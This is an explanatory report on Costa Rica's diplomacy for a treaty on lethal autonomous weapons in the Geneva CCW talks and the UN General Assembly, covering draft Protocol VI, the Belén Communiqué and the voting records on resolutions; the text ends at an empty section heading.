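# Costa Rica's United Nations diplomacy on lethal autonomous weapons

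## Two UN forums and a country without an army

Costa Rica, a Central American republic of about five million people, has had no standing army since 1948. In two UN forums, its diplomats argue for a treaty that would ban some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. In Geneva, the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty on arms that cause excessive injury or strike indiscriminately, have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 but can make decisions only if no party objects. In New York, every UN member state has a vote in the General Assembly, which can pass resolutions by majority, but these are only recommendations. In November 2026, the CCW parties agreed to develop an instrument but left open whether it would be legally binding.

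### Autonomous weapons

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects targets and applies force to them without further human intervention. One example is the close-in weapon system, a radar-guided gun that warships carry as a last defence against missiles. Once a crew member switches it to automatic, the radar tracks approaching objects, a computer checks whether their speed and course match those of a missile, and the gun fires at those that do. The crew can stop it from firing, but nobody on board chooses which missile it shoots at.

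The same mechanism underlies the definition in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), a position paper from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the laws of war. Sensors detect heat, shape, movement or a radar signature, and the weapon strikes whatever fits a generalised "target profile". Whoever switched it on therefore cannot know in advance exactly what it will hit, or when and where. A weapon can work this way without artificial intelligence. Landmines meet the definition, as do some loitering munitions, which hover over an area before diving on a target. The definition excludes missiles that lock on to a target someone has already chosen and software that only helps an officer decide.

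Armed forces already use autonomous weapons. According to the ICRC, they use them mostly against missiles, radars and warships, in places without civilians, and nearly always with an operator watching who can intervene. The ICRC worries that armed forces are loosening those limits just as they start to use AI in targeting. A treaty would have to distinguish between acceptable and unacceptable weapons in a class that includes autonomous guns on ships, which helps explain why the proposals would ban some autonomous weapons and regulate others.

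A person operating a remotely piloted drone selects the target and fires. For that reason, the ICRC's older *Autonomous weapon systems Q and A* put drones and autonomous weapons in separate categories. The ICRC's newer guidance on drones is more careful, because some drones could have functions that select and strike targets on their own. Those drones would count as autonomous weapons, though they might look identical to remotely piloted ones.

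States have not agreed on a legal definition of lethal autonomous weapons, though the CCW's expert group has drafted one. The 18 December 2025 version of the CCW GGE on LAWS's *Rolling Text* describes a "lethal autonomous weapon system" as a combination of weapons and technical components that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator intervening in those tasks. A system still counts if an operator sets the target's parameters beforehand. Despite the word "lethal", it also counts if its user intends only to destroy equipment or to injure.

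### How Geneva decides

The CCW is a 1980 framework treaty with separate protocols, each on one kind of weapon. One protocol restricts mines and booby traps, and another bans blinding lasers. States that join choose which protocols to accept. The treaty has 128 parties, according to *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026). A further protocol could cover autonomous weapons.

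The UN hosts the meetings and provides the secretariat, but only the parties decide, and they decide by consensus. Consensus here does not require enthusiasm. It requires that no party objects, which means that any one of the 128 can stop a decision. A new protocol has to pass that test several times over:

1. The parties agree to have experts discuss a subject.
2. The experts agree on a report.
3. The parties agree to open negotiations, often at a Review Conference, which meets about every five years and can set new mandates.
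4. The negotiators agree on a text.

Only then does each state decide for itself whether to ratify, and a state that stays out takes on no obligation.

The parties took their first step on autonomous weapons in 2013, when they decided to hold informal expert meetings, which began the following year. In 2016 the Fifth Review Conference replaced these meetings with a Group of Governmental Experts (the Group), which is open to every party and, despite its name, consists largely of diplomats. The Group had found some common ground by 2023, when, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, it concluded that states should limit the types of targets and the duration and scope of operations, and must not deploy a system that cannot comply with international law.

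In November 2023 the parties gave the Group its mandate for 2024 to 2026, which the Meeting of the High Contracting Parties to the CCW's *Final report* (2025) reproduces. The Group was to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", along with other possible measures. "Elements" are the possible contents of an agreement, not a finished text. An "instrument" could be a protocol that binds the states that ratify it or a political declaration that binds nobody. The phrase "without prejudging its nature" allowed states that disagreed on this to go on drafting together.

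The Group had ten days a year for this work. The parties had hoped it would finish before the end of 2025, but it took nearly all the time it was allowed. Its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, circulated successive drafts of the elements, which delegates call the rolling text. UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office, lists a revised draft of the final report dated 3 September 2026. In den Bosch told the Review Conference's preparatory committee that the Group had adopted the report by consensus on 4 September, the last day of its final session (transcript in United Nations, 2026).

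The CCW has trouble even with matters much smaller than a treaty. In September 2025 the regional groups of states reported that they could not find anyone to chair that year's annual Meeting of the High Contracting Parties. In October one of the groups put forward a Ugandan ambassador, on the understanding that the meeting would shrink from three days to one and hold no general debate. Costa Rica is not on the meeting's published list of participants, although it had signed two joint working papers for it.

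The consensus rule also means that a large bloc can fail to get what it wants. Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition of non-governmental organisations that campaigns for a treaty, counted 66 of the 128 CCW parties that had said by August 2026 they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the Group's text. The Review Conference met from 16 to 20 November and, Ziegler reports, ended without a specific mandate to negotiate a legally binding ban.

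### How New York decides

The First Committee is the General Assembly's committee on disarmament and international security. All 193 UN members sit on it, including those that never joined the CCW. In October, a state or group of states submits a draft resolution. Other states may co-sponsor the draft by adding their names, which shows stronger support than voting for it. The Committee then votes, and the draft passes if a majority of those voting support it.

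A First Committee vote only recommends a draft resolution to the full Assembly, where the same 193 states vote on it again, usually in December. The report of the UN General Assembly First Committee (2025) lists many drafts that the Committee "recommends" for adoption, on subjects from the transparency of military spending to a nuclear-weapon-free zone in Africa.

No state has a veto in this process, and the result is not binding. For example, the 2025 resolution on autonomous weapons (draft L.41) "calls upon" the CCW parties to work towards completing the Group's elements, with a view to future negotiation, as Stop Killer Robots (2025) reported. A government could still object to this in Geneva afterwards, however it had voted.

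Resolutions can, however, direct UN officials to prepare a report or organize meetings, which is how the Assembly arranged two days of consultations on autonomous weapons in New York in May 2025. The Assembly can also start or finish a treaty by vote. It opened the negotiations that produced the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons. In 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked the Arms Trade Treaty, which sets rules for international transfers of conventional arms, at a conference that worked by consensus. Within days the Assembly adopted the text by vote. Treaties made this way still bind only the states that join them.

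### The army that Costa Rica abolished

In the spring of 1948 Costa Rica fought a civil war that lasted about six weeks and killed some 2,000 people. José Figueres Ferrer, who led the winning side, became head of a provisional government, and on 1 December he abolished the army in a ceremony in San José, the capital. A new constitution followed in 1949.

Article 12 of the *Constitución Política de la República de Costa Rica de 1949* (1949) prohibits the army as a permanent institution ("Se proscribe el ejército como institución permanente") and provides for the police forces necessary to keep public order. The ban is narrower than its reputation, because the article also allows the state to organise military forces under an agreement among the states of the continent or for national defence. Costa Rica could therefore lawfully raise troops if someone attacked it. Both police and soldiers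 must remain subordinate to the civil power, and neither may deliberate or make public declarations, individually or as a body.

Costa Rica has no army, but it does have an armed police force. The Public Force (*Fuerza Pública*), in its present form since 1996, answers to the Ministry of Public Security. It polices towns, patrols the borders and handles riots, and the ministry also has an air surveillance service. Costa Rican diplomats nonetheless cite the abolition of the army when they argue for disarmament, and the country marks Army Abolition Day on 1 December.

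Costa Rica has a long record on disarmament. Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *Costa Rica*, a country profile from a project that favours the nuclear ban, records that the state has joined all seven key treaties on weapons of mass destruction. It ratified the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1970, the Biological Weapons Convention in 1973, the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1996, the nuclear test ban in 2001 and the nuclear ban treaty in 2018, and it has belonged to Latin America's nuclear-weapon-free zone since 1969. Renouncing such weapons is easy for a state that never had any, so its work on making new rules is probably better evidence of its commitment. The Costa Rican ambassador Elayne Whyte Gómez presided over the 2017 nuclear ban negotiations, and Costa Rica was one of seven states that co-authored the 2006 General Assembly resolution that began the process leading to the Arms Trade Treaty.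 On the use of explosive weapons in towns and cities, INEW's *Costa Rica*, a profile by a network of campaigning organisations, traces Costa Rican statements back to at least 2013. The country later endorsed a political declaration on the subject, and in October 2025 its ambassador announced that it would host the second conference on that declaration in San José from 18 to 20 November.

### Who speaks for the country

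The foreign ministry sets the policy. Its mission in New York covers the First Committee and the Assembly, and its mission in Geneva covers the CCW.

Maritza Chan Valverde has been the most visible individual. She chaired the First Committee in its 2024–25 session, and Reaching Critical Will's *Statements to the 2025 Informal Consultations on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025) lists her as chair among the opening speakers at the May meetings in New York. A chair speaks for the Committee, so her remarks there are not a statement of national policy. Costa Rica spoke separately in five of the six thematic sessions. By that autumn she was again speaking for her government, as Permanent Representative in New York, when she announced the San José conference (Chan-Valverde, 2025, *First Committee General Debate*). On 24 August 2026, as the ministry's head of disarmament, she urged states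 meeting in Geneva to stop running overlapping agreements on conventional arms as disconnected processes (Chan Valverde, 2026, *Arms Trade Treaty 12th Conference of States Parties*).

Laura Fernández succeeded Rodrigo Chaves as president in May 2026, promising continuity, and her cabinet soon filled both UN posts with political appointees. Villalobos (2026), in *Canciller*, reports that Boris Marchegiani, a businessman and former secretary-general of the ruling party, went to New York, and that Mario Zamora, a human rights lawyer who had been Chaves's security minister, went to Geneva. Zamora had no previous diplomatic career. The foreign minister, Manuel Tovar, defended both choices and said Marchegiani's outlook matched the government's foreign policy.

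Fernández dismissed Tovar on 24 September, after 139 days, the shortest tenure of any foreign minister since 1948 according to La Nación's *Manuel Tovar se convierte en el canciller de Costa Rica que duró…* The dispute concerned his handling of a meeting of the "Shield of the Americas" and had no apparent connection with autonomous weapons. Marchegiani's short speech to the UN that month focused on Costa Rica's support for Grynspan, its candidate for UN Secretary-General, and its concern about Nicaragua, according to La Nación's *Rebeca Grynspan y Nicaragua marcaron el breve discurso ante la ONU*. None of this is evidence of a new policy on weapons, and Chan Valverde was still running the disarmament portfolio in August, but the people above her were new. On 5 October, six weeks before the Review Conference opened, Fernández named Ana Elena Pinto as foreign minister. Villalobos (2026), in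 *Laura Fernández elige a diplomática de carrera para reemplazar a Manuel Tovar*, notes that the appointment returned the ministry to a career diplomat.

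## What Costa Rica asks for, and its reasons

The position that Ana Elena Pinto inherited dates from October 2013, when Costa Rica warned the General Assembly that "many problems identified with the use of armed drones would be exacerbated" as robotic weapons became more autonomous. Human Rights Watch, which wants a ban, quotes the warning in *Stopping Killer Robots* (2020), its survey of 97 countries' positions.

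In Human Rights Watch's paraphrase, Costa Rica called for a pre-emptive ban in April 2016 and cited the CCW protocol on blinding lasers as a precedent for acting before a weapon spreads. The organisation counts Costa Rica among 30 countries that had called for a ban by 2020, though they did not all want the same ban. China, for example, wanted to ban the use of such weapons but not their development or production.

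Human Rights Watch uses "ban" to mean prohibiting weapons that lack meaningful human control. Meaningful human control is a disputed standard for how far people must understand, limit and be able to stop a weapon's use of force. Costa Rica had proposed applying it to the "critical functions" of weapons, which in these debates means selecting and attacking a target.

### From a ban to a draft treaty

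In March 2022 Costa Rica and nine other delegations proposed a plan for reaching a treaty, the *Roadmap Towards a New Protocol on Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022), which the CCW Group of Governmental Experts published but did not endorse. The ten delegations wanted the Group's next mandate to open negotiations on a legally binding instrument. Four months later Costa Rica helped submit a draft of one, which the Group published as *Draft Protocol VI* (2022), so called because the CCW already had five protocols.

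Costa Rica is certainly an author of the 2022 document, but sources differ on the number of co-authors. The document itself names eleven states, while *Proposals Related to Emerging Technologies in the Area of Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Anand and Puscas, 2023), a comparison from the UN's disarmament research institute, lists only eight. UNODA lists fourteen submitters, including Costa Rica, for the revised version of May 2023.

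The 2022 text has seven articles over three pages. Article 2 defines autonomous weapon systems as weapons with autonomy in "selecting, targeting, and engaging to apply force without human intervention". The word "lethal" does not appear. The article also defines meaningful human control as the human judgment and intervention needed to keep people responsible for decisions to use a weapon. Operators must be able to supervise the weapon effectively, direct or prevent its actions, and shut it down. Article 1 limits the protocol to "emerging technologies", so it is unclear whether the rules would cover a warship's close-in gun, which is a decades-old design.

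Article 3 contains the prohibition. No party may develop, produce, possess, acquire, deploy, transfer or use an autonomous weapon if it meets two conditions:

- its autonomous functions are designed for attacks outside meaningful human control; *and*
- its use does not comply with the principles of the law of war or "the dictates of public conscience".

The second condition covers weapons that cannot distinguish among civilians, enemy combatants, and combatants who are out of the fight because of wounds or surrender. It also covers weapons that cause unnecessary suffering or are inherently indiscriminate.

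Under the regulations in the rest of Article 3, each party must keep meaningful human control over any weapon with autonomy throughout its life cycle, including by remote deactivation. Each must also register and track its autonomous weapons, so that investigators can hold both the chain of command and the manufacturers to account. Two other duties are worded more loosely, referring to "weapon systems" without the word "autonomous". Parties must ensure that these systems do not rely on data that amplifies social bias and do not cause lasting environmental damage. Read literally, the environmental duty would also cover conventional weapons such as artillery, which would be a surprisingly broad commitment for any army that uses them.

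Article 4 requires states to review new or modified weapons, including those that change through self-learning, for compliance with international law. States must also be transparent about "all aspects" of developing autonomous weapons. That clause has no exception for military secrets, although a separate clause on research makes allowance for national security. Article 5, on risk, requires safeguards against hacking and against weapons reaching terrorists or other armed groups.

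Compliance is the weakest part of the draft. Each party must prevent and suppress violations by people under its jurisdiction, the parties must consult one another about problems, and every year they must meet and report on their own compliance. The CCW's small support unit would circulate the reports. The draft provides for no inspections and no penalties for states that break the rules.

The sponsors described the 2023 revision in a joint submission in the United Nations' *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024), the Secretary-General's compilation of states' views. The revision has a preamble and eight articles, because the sponsors gave the regulations their own article, borrowing from draft articles that a US-led group had proposed in March 2023. The regulations now included rigorous testing and limits on the types of target, the duration, area and scale of use, and the complexity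 of data processing. *The CCW Review Process Within Arms-Producers and Non-Producers* (Medeiros and Poty, 2023) lists legal reviews, risk assessments and voluntary exchange of good practice among the revised draft's measures, so the substance of Articles 4 and 5 seems to have survived.

### Two loitering munitions

One loitering munition might home in on the emissions of air-defence radars, while another might carry a camera and dive on anything with the shape and heat of a person. Both would be autonomous weapons under Article 2, because sensors and software pick the target. Whether the 2022 text bans either one depends on what it attacks and on whether an operator can still intervene after launch.

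| | Operator can supervise and abort | Nobody can intervene after launch |
|---|---|---|
| **Attacks radars** | Regulated | Arguably not banned, but in breach of the duty to keep human control |
| **Attacks people** | Regulated, on a literal reading | Banned |

A radar munition that nobody can recall meets the first condition of the ban, but it is harder to say whether it meets the second. Its use might comply with the law of war over open sea, if every radar within range belongs to an enemy warship. Near an airport, it might home in on an air traffic control radar, which would violate that law. So the ban could depend on where an army uses the weapon, which is awkward because the ban also covers development and possession. One could reply that any attack outside human control offends the public conscience, but then every weapon that met the first condition would also meet the second, making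 the second redundant. In practice the problem matters less than it seems to, because the duty to keep meaningful human control applies even if the ban does not. A state would have to add a way to recall the munition or stop using it.

The munition that attacks people cannot tell a soldier from a farmer, or a fighter from someone surrendering. If nobody can intervene, it meets both conditions and the draft bans it. If it has a live video link and an abort button, it no longer clearly meets the first condition, because the operator can draw the distinctions that the software cannot. The success of a treaty like this would depend on questions such as whether one operator watching a dozen of these feeds is supervising the munitions "effectively".

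The Roadmap had a stricter test, which placed a weapon outside meaningful human control "by definition" if the operator relies on autonomous functions to select and attack targets with lethal force and the system has not identified the targets before activation. A munition sent to search for any radar that starts transmitting would probably fail that test even with an abort button, at least if the radar had a crew. The sponsors left the test out of the 2022 draft. They describe the 2023 revision as banning weapons that people cannot use with meaningful human control, and they mention no second condition. The ban would then probably cover both munitions that nobody can recall.

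The Red Cross proposes a different rule. In a working paper for the Group's last session, the ICRC (2026) recommends banning autonomous weapons designed or used to target people directly and limiting the others to "military objectives by nature", meaning objects that are military in themselves, such as air-defence radars. Under that rule, the munition that attacks people would be banned even with the video link.

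### What Costa Rica has said since 2024

Costa Rica also sent the Secretary-General its own submission, dated 24 May 2024, which remains the fullest statement of its position. The submission asks for a "complete prohibition" of autonomous weapons that select and attack targets without meaningful human control, including any whose functions people cannot predict, explain or track. It also asks for an instrument to regulate autonomous weapons. Costa Rica prefers to leave out the word "lethal", arguing that whether a weapon kills depends on its use, not its design.

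In its submission, Costa Rica said operators should be able to adjust targets as the surroundings change, restrict the system's autonomy and switch it off, within limits of time and space. They should also be able to explain the system's actions afterwards. Costa Rica wanted a mandate to negotiate "within the framework of the United Nations", which could mean Geneva or New York, and it wanted civil society, academics and companies to take part.

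Costa Rica's speeches since then have covered the subject much more briefly, and their demands vary. In April 2025 Ávila (2025), a diplomat at the New York mission, told the Disarmament Commission, a UN body that discusses disarmament and makes recommendations, that binding instruments should ensure meaningful human control over "these technologies", meaning artificial intelligence and other emerging technologies in general. On 24 September then foreign minister André Tinoco (2025) urged the General Assembly to conclude a binding instrument on autonomous weapons "before 2026", with both prohibitions and regulations. The deadline was three months away, and states had not begun negotiating a treaty.

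A month later, on 23 October, Chan-Valverde (2025) asked the First Committee for "legally binding instruments that prohibit fully autonomous weapons systems", rigorous export controls on dual-use technology (technology with both civilian and military uses), and robust frameworks for transparency and accountability. She had just mentioned the conversion of commercial technology for military purposes. She said nothing about regulating the autonomous weapons that a ban would not cover.

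On 9 April 2026 Pizarro Campos (2026), also of the New York mission, told the Disarmament Commission that no autonomous system should select or attack targets without "effective and verifiable human control". He asked the Commission to turn this into principles agreed between states. He did not call for a treaty, which may have more to do with the forum than with a change of policy, since the Commission does not negotiate treaties. The demand that control be verifiable is new and hard to meet. A camera feed may show an outsider that an operator was watching, but not whether the operator could have stopped the attack, and a munition with an abort link may look just like one without. The 2022 draft provides only for national registers and annual self-reporting, so Costa Rica will need to propose much more if it wants other states to be able to verify human control.

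### Is a ban the same as two tiers?

The two-tier approach prohibits some autonomous weapons outright and regulates the design and use of the others. A ban on fully autonomous weapons is only the first tier of this approach. If "fully autonomous" means "without meaningful human control", as Human Rights Watch uses the term, then Chan-Valverde and André Tinoco wanted to prohibit the same weapons, and André Tinoco also wanted rules for others.

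Other governments also combine a ban with regulation, though they differ from Costa Rica and from each other on what to regulate. In the United Nations compilation, Egypt calls for a "two-tiered approach" that would ban fully autonomous weapons and regulate other military uses of AI. Cuba wants to prohibit fully autonomous weapons and regulate semi-autonomous ones, including drones. Costa Rica's proposed regulation covers weapons with autonomy, not military AI at large. The 2022 draft that the Philippines co-authored would likewise require regulation of "other autonomous weapon systems" so that people keep control of them, according to the Philippine News Agency.

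The difference matters most for weapons that few people would call fully autonomous, such as the ship's gun with a crew member at the off switch. A ban alone would add no new rules for that gun. The two-tier approach would require the navy to keep the crew member there, with enough information and time to use the switch.

Costa Rica's demands are therefore consistent if one treats the drafts and the 2024 submission as the policy and the speeches as summaries of it. The 2024 submission obscures this by first supporting an instrument "to prohibit autonomous weapons systems", without qualification, and only later narrowing this to systems that lack human control. Read alone, the opening would ban the ship's gun. Costa Rica's position has also changed since 2016. Its early call, at least in Human Rights Watch's summary, was for a ban, whereas the texts it has co-authored since 2022 contain a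 second tier.

### The reasons

Costa Rica's legal argument begins with the limits of software's judgment. The law of war requires attackers to distinguish civilians from combatants and to weigh expected harm to civilians against military advantage. In its 2024 submission, Costa Rica wrote that autonomous weapons have a "limited ability to make context-specific decisions, as humans would". It added that weapons which do not preserve human judgment and intervention "cannot comply with the principles of international law". The second claim is much stronger because it would still apply if the software improved.

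The Roadmap called autonomous weapons that armies cannot use lawfully "de facto already prohibited", but argued that a treaty is still needed because existing law leaves too much open, above all how much control people must keep. Pizarro Campos made both points in one paragraph of his speech, saying that AI in weapons raises questions "that international law has not yet answered" and then that humanitarian law demands human control. The two statements are compatible if the law requires control without specifying how much. States that oppose a treaty start from much the same premise and conclude that existing law is enough.

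Suppose an autonomous munition kills a family. The commander did not choose them as targets, the operator may have had seconds to react, and the programmer had never heard of the place. Costa Rica fears that such cases will "facilitate impunity", and wants every decision to be traceable to a person. The Roadmap reaffirmed that the state itself would still be responsible, so the gap in accountability mainly concerns individuals. The draft addresses this gap with the register in Article 3.

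Costa Rica also objects on grounds of dignity, and this objection would hold even if the weapons never made a mistake. In 2024 Costa Rica wrote that delegating life-and-death decisions to them "reduces human beings to mere data points". The argument applies strongly to a munition that attacks people by their shape but very little to one that attacks an unoccupied radar. The Red Cross's proposed ban on targeting people therefore fits this reason better than the draft that Costa Rica co-wrote. Costa Rica also worries that these systems will reproduce judgments that discriminate against vulnerable groups. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2024 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* lists a working paper on bias that Costa Rica submitted with Canada, Germany, Ireland, Mexico and Panama.

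Costa Rica's argument about proliferation most closely reflects its own circumstances, because the country lies on trafficking routes. Its 2024 submission describes criminal groups using autonomous weapons to protect drug shipments, control territory and attack police, emergency services and civilians, and hackers taking over the weapons' targeting. In his 2025 speech, André Tinoco described criminal networks turning migration routes through the region into illicit corridors, although he did not connect them with autonomous weapons. A treaty between states would not bind a cartel, so the safeguards against diversion in Article 5 and the export controls that Chan-Valverde asked for address the problem more directly than the ban does. Even those would have trouble stopping a weapon assembled from commercial drones and freely available software.

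Costa Rica also argues that weapons that fight without soldiers could make war easier to start, and that their development has already set off an arms race. Pizarro Campos said that each capability states deploy without a legal framework "reduces the margin for negotiating one".

Costa Rica never quite makes the argument one might expect to come first, that a country without an army depends on law for its security and so has a special interest in rules for these weapons. It comes close only once, in its 2024 submission, which opens "As a neutral country and unarmed democracy". In the rest of that sentence, Costa Rica reaffirms its commitment to peace, multilateralism, the UN Charter and international law. It does not say that it relies on that law for protection, or that autonomous weapons threaten an unarmed state more than an armed one, and it does not return to the point in the five sets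 of reasons that follow.

Ávila, André Tinoco, Chan-Valverde and Pizarro Campos did not mention the absence of an army in their speeches. André Tinoco did say that Costa Rica's influence at the UN does not depend on its size, but that is a claim about small states. The full argument is a reasonable inference from Costa Rica's situation, and its diplomats may well believe it, but when they mention the missing army in these statements, they use it as a credential. When they describe a danger to Costa Rica's own region, they talk about drug gangs, and a neighbour with an army could make the same argument.

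## The coalitions and resolutions Costa Rica led or joined

In February 2023, Costa Rica hosted a conference at which nearly all of its neighbours, most of which have armies, joined it in calling for a treaty. The conference is the only large initiative on autonomous weapons that Costa Rica has led itself. It has also put its name to the General Assembly resolutions that Austria has led since then and to the joint statements that Brazil has led in Geneva.

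### The Belén Communiqué

The Costa Rican government and FUNPADEM, a local peace and democracy foundation, held a regional conference on the effects of autonomous weapons on people and societies on 23 and 24 February 2023. Most accounts place it in San José, but the Tico Times' *Latin America warns of the urgent need for autonomous weapons legislation* (2023) places it in Heredia, just outside the capital. Heredia fits the name of the outcome document, which refers to Belén, a canton of Heredia province.

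The conference was the first time governments from the region had met on this subject, according to *Regional Solidarity Crucial in Future Treaty Negotiations*, a Just Security article by Bonnie Docherty and Mary Wareham of Human Rights Watch. Docherty also spoke at the conference, so the article is a participant's account. Thirteen countries from other regions sent observers: Austria, Belgium, France, Germany, Ireland, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Nigeria, the Philippines, Russia, Switzerland and the United States. Docherty and Wareham name Russia, the United States and India as the states that have most consistently resisted a treaty. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, and the president of the Red Cross, Mirjana Spoljaric Egger, both told the conference that they wanted a treaty.

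Just Security reports that the states that adopted the Belén Communiqué agreed to work together for the "urgent negotiation" of a binding treaty with both bans and rules on autonomy in weapons. They called meaningful human control "paramount" to prevent the further dehumanisation of war and to keep individuals and states accountable for what their weapons do. They also invoked the Martens Clause, a provision of the law of war that appeals to the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience. Costa Rica had made the same appeal to conscience the year before in the draft Protocol VI it co-wrote.

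This is a fairly light commitment. The signatories promised to promote negotiations, but they did not define the weapons they wanted to ban, set a deadline or choose a forum. Sponsorship of the General Assembly's first resolution on the subject, eight months later, is a rough test of what the promise meant in practice. Eleven Latin American and Caribbean states sponsored it, about a third of the region.

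Sources differ on how many states adopted the communiqué. *Latin American and Caribbean states lead the way towards a treaty* (2023), by Article 36, a British group that campaigns on weapons, gives the number as 33, as does Stop Killer Robots (2023). Docherty and Wareham write "over 30" and "nearly every country". Latin America and the Caribbean have exactly 33 independent states, so a count of 33 would mean that every country in the region adopted it. Somebody may have mistaken the size of the region for the number of signatories, but "more than 30" is correct either way.

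### Why the venue mattered

In early 2023 the talks in Geneva were stalled. Docherty and Wareham date the last substantive agreement there to 2019, when the CCW parties adopted guiding principles. They write that a few military powers, notably Russia, had repeatedly blocked moves towards negotiations since 2021. At a conference outside the CCW, no state from another region could stop Latin American governments from agreeing on a text, and Russia attended only as an observer.

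The venue also brought in several Caribbean states that do not belong to the CCW and had no vote in Geneva on rules for weapons that might one day reach them. Article 36 counted their inclusion among the conference's main achievements, along with making it normal for governments to work on the issue outside the CCW. The communiqué refers only to "other multilateral fora" besides the CCW, without naming any, though Mexico and Trinidad and Tobago spoke at the conference in favour of acting through bodies such as the General Assembly or the Human Rights Council.

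Docherty and Wareham went much further, arguing that supporters of a treaty should leave the CCW and negotiate either independently, as states did for the bans on landmines and cluster munitions, or through the General Assembly, as they did for the nuclear ban. They wrote that like-minded states had produced strong treaties in 15 months or less by voting instead of requiring consensus. However, the states that build the most advanced autonomous weapons would probably not join a treaty made this way. Costa Rica has not adopted this position in its published statements, and its 2024 request for a mandate "within the framework of the United Nations" would rule out the independent route.

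The Belén Communiqué called for new law, unlike two other initiatives on military AI from a week earlier. On 16 February, the United States had proposed a political declaration, and a conference in The Hague had ended with a "call to action" that 57 countries endorsed, by the Dutch government's count. Both concerned the responsible use of military AI under existing law.

In March 2023, 22 leaders at the Ibero-American Summit in the Dominican Republic issued a special statement on the social and humanitarian impact of autonomous weapons, and the foreign ministers of the Central American Integration System, a regional bloc to which Costa Rica belongs, issued a joint communiqué, according to Stop Killer Robots. Luxembourg hosted a conference on 25 and 26 April. Trinidad and Tobago hosted another regional conference on 5 and 6 September. This is the clearest case of a state following Costa Rica's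 example, because Trinidad and Tobago had attended the February conference.

### Three resolutions, from the first day

Austria brought a resolution on autonomous weapons to the First Committee in October 2023. Stop Killer Robots' *164 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2023) describes it as building on a joint statement on the subject that 70 states had delivered in the committee a year earlier. Before the resolution was formally submitted, Stop Killer Robots reported that Costa Rica was among the first ten states to join Austria as co-sponsors.

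States can sponsor a draft when it is first submitted or add their names later. United Nations records show that Costa Rica was an original sponsor in 2023, 2024 and 2025. The table below shows each vote as states in favour, against and abstaining.

| Resolution | Committee vote | Assembly vote | Original sponsors | Final sponsors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 78/241 (2023) | 164–5–8 | 152–4–11 | 27 | 43 |
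| 79/62 (2024) | 161–3–13 | 166–3–15 | 16 | 28 |
| 80/57 (2025) | 156–5–8 | 164–6–7 | 21 | 31 |

Costa Rica is one of only 13 states that were original sponsors of all three resolutions, and by this measure it belongs to the small core of states behind them. The 13 include Austria, which leads the resolutions, and nine of the ten states that first joined it in 2023. The tenth, Germany, sponsored only the first resolution, as did Italy and the Netherlands.

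In resolution 78/241, adopted in 2023, the General Assembly asked the Secretary-General to collect the views of governments, the Red Cross, civil society, scientists and industry on autonomous weapons and to report the following year. It also put the subject on the agenda for its next session, which established a regular discussion in New York of an issue previously discussed mostly in Geneva. The preamble acknowledges Costa Rica's February conference and those in The Hague, Luxembourg and Trinidad and Tobago.

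Belarus, India, Mali and Russia voted against the resolution in the Assembly, according to Human Rights Watch's *Killer robots UN vote should spur action treaty* (2024). China, Iran, Israel, North Korea, Saudi Arabia and Türkiye were among the 11 that abstained. Support appears to have dropped by 12 votes from the committee stage. Absences probably explain most of the drop, since ten fewer states took part in the Assembly's vote, which was held three days before Christmas.

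The Secretary-General's report came out in August 2024. It drew on 58 submissions from more than 73 countries and 33 from the Red Cross and civil society groups, according to Human Rights Watch's *Killer robots UN vote should spur treaty negotiations* (2024). One of these was Costa Rica's submission of May 2024, which is the fullest statement of its policy and resulted from a resolution it had sponsored.

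In 2024, the next resolution, 79/62, set up two days of consultations in New York in May 2025. All UN members could attend, whether or not they belonged to the CCW, and so could observer states, the Red Cross and civil society. This gave the Caribbean states outside the CCW the kind of access they first had at Belén.

The sponsors had to weaken the text before it was adopted. According to Stop Killer Robots' *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2024), a few "highly-militarised states" demanded changes that greatly narrowed it. The adopted version required the consultations to support the Group's work in Geneva and not compete with it, but they could take up questions that the Group had not discussed in detail, such as ethics and human rights. Ninety-six states attended the consultations, about half the UN's membership.

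The third resolution went through the First Committee in 2025 as draft L.41. In its main request, the Assembly called on the parties to the CCW "to work towards completing the set of elements", with a view to future negotiations. It ordered no new report or further consultations, and only encouraged states to "conduct further exchanges". Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025) calls it "extremely disappointing" that the text does not launch treaty negotiations.

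(The UN library's entry for the adopted resolution also lists China and Russia among additional sponsors. This is almost certainly a cataloguing error. The entry takes those names from the record of a different meeting from the one at which the Assembly voted, and they do not appear in the entry for the draft.)

In 2026, a fourth resolution won 163 votes in committee, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. Whether Costa Rica sponsored this one too is unconfirmed.

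### What L.41 leaves out

On 24 September 2025, Costa Rica's foreign minister urged the Assembly to conclude a binding treaty before the end of the year. On 14 October, Costa Rica sponsored a draft that would not have started negotiations on such a treaty.

L.41 differs widely from Costa Rica's position on almost every point. Costa Rica wants a legally binding instrument, but the request to the CCW parties refers only to "an instrument". The preamble mentions a legally binding one when the Assembly notes that the Secretary-General has called for it. The two-tier approach also appears in the preamble. Costa Rica's central standard, meaningful human control, is missing, and the preamble instead stresses "the importance of the role of humans in the use of force". Costa Rica had left open whether negotiations should take place in Geneva or New York, while L.41 clearly favors Geneva. The resolution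 encourages states outside the CCW to join it.

Costa Rica most likely sponsored the weaker text because a resolution can only recommend, so its value depends on how many states support it, and demanding a treaty would have lost some of that support. Costa Rica could still make its full demand in its own name. It did so on 23 October, nine days after sponsoring the resolution, when Chan-Valverde asked the First Committee for binding prohibitions.

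The votes are only modest evidence that this strategy worked. In committee, 164 states voted yes in 2023, 161 in 2024, 156 in 2025 and 163 in 2026, so the cautious wording kept a large majority but did not enlarge it. It also did not win over the firmest opponents, since six states voted against the 2025 resolution in the Assembly, up from three the year before. But nobody knows how many votes a call for treaty negotiations would have received, and the majority might have been much smaller.

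### Brazil's group in Geneva

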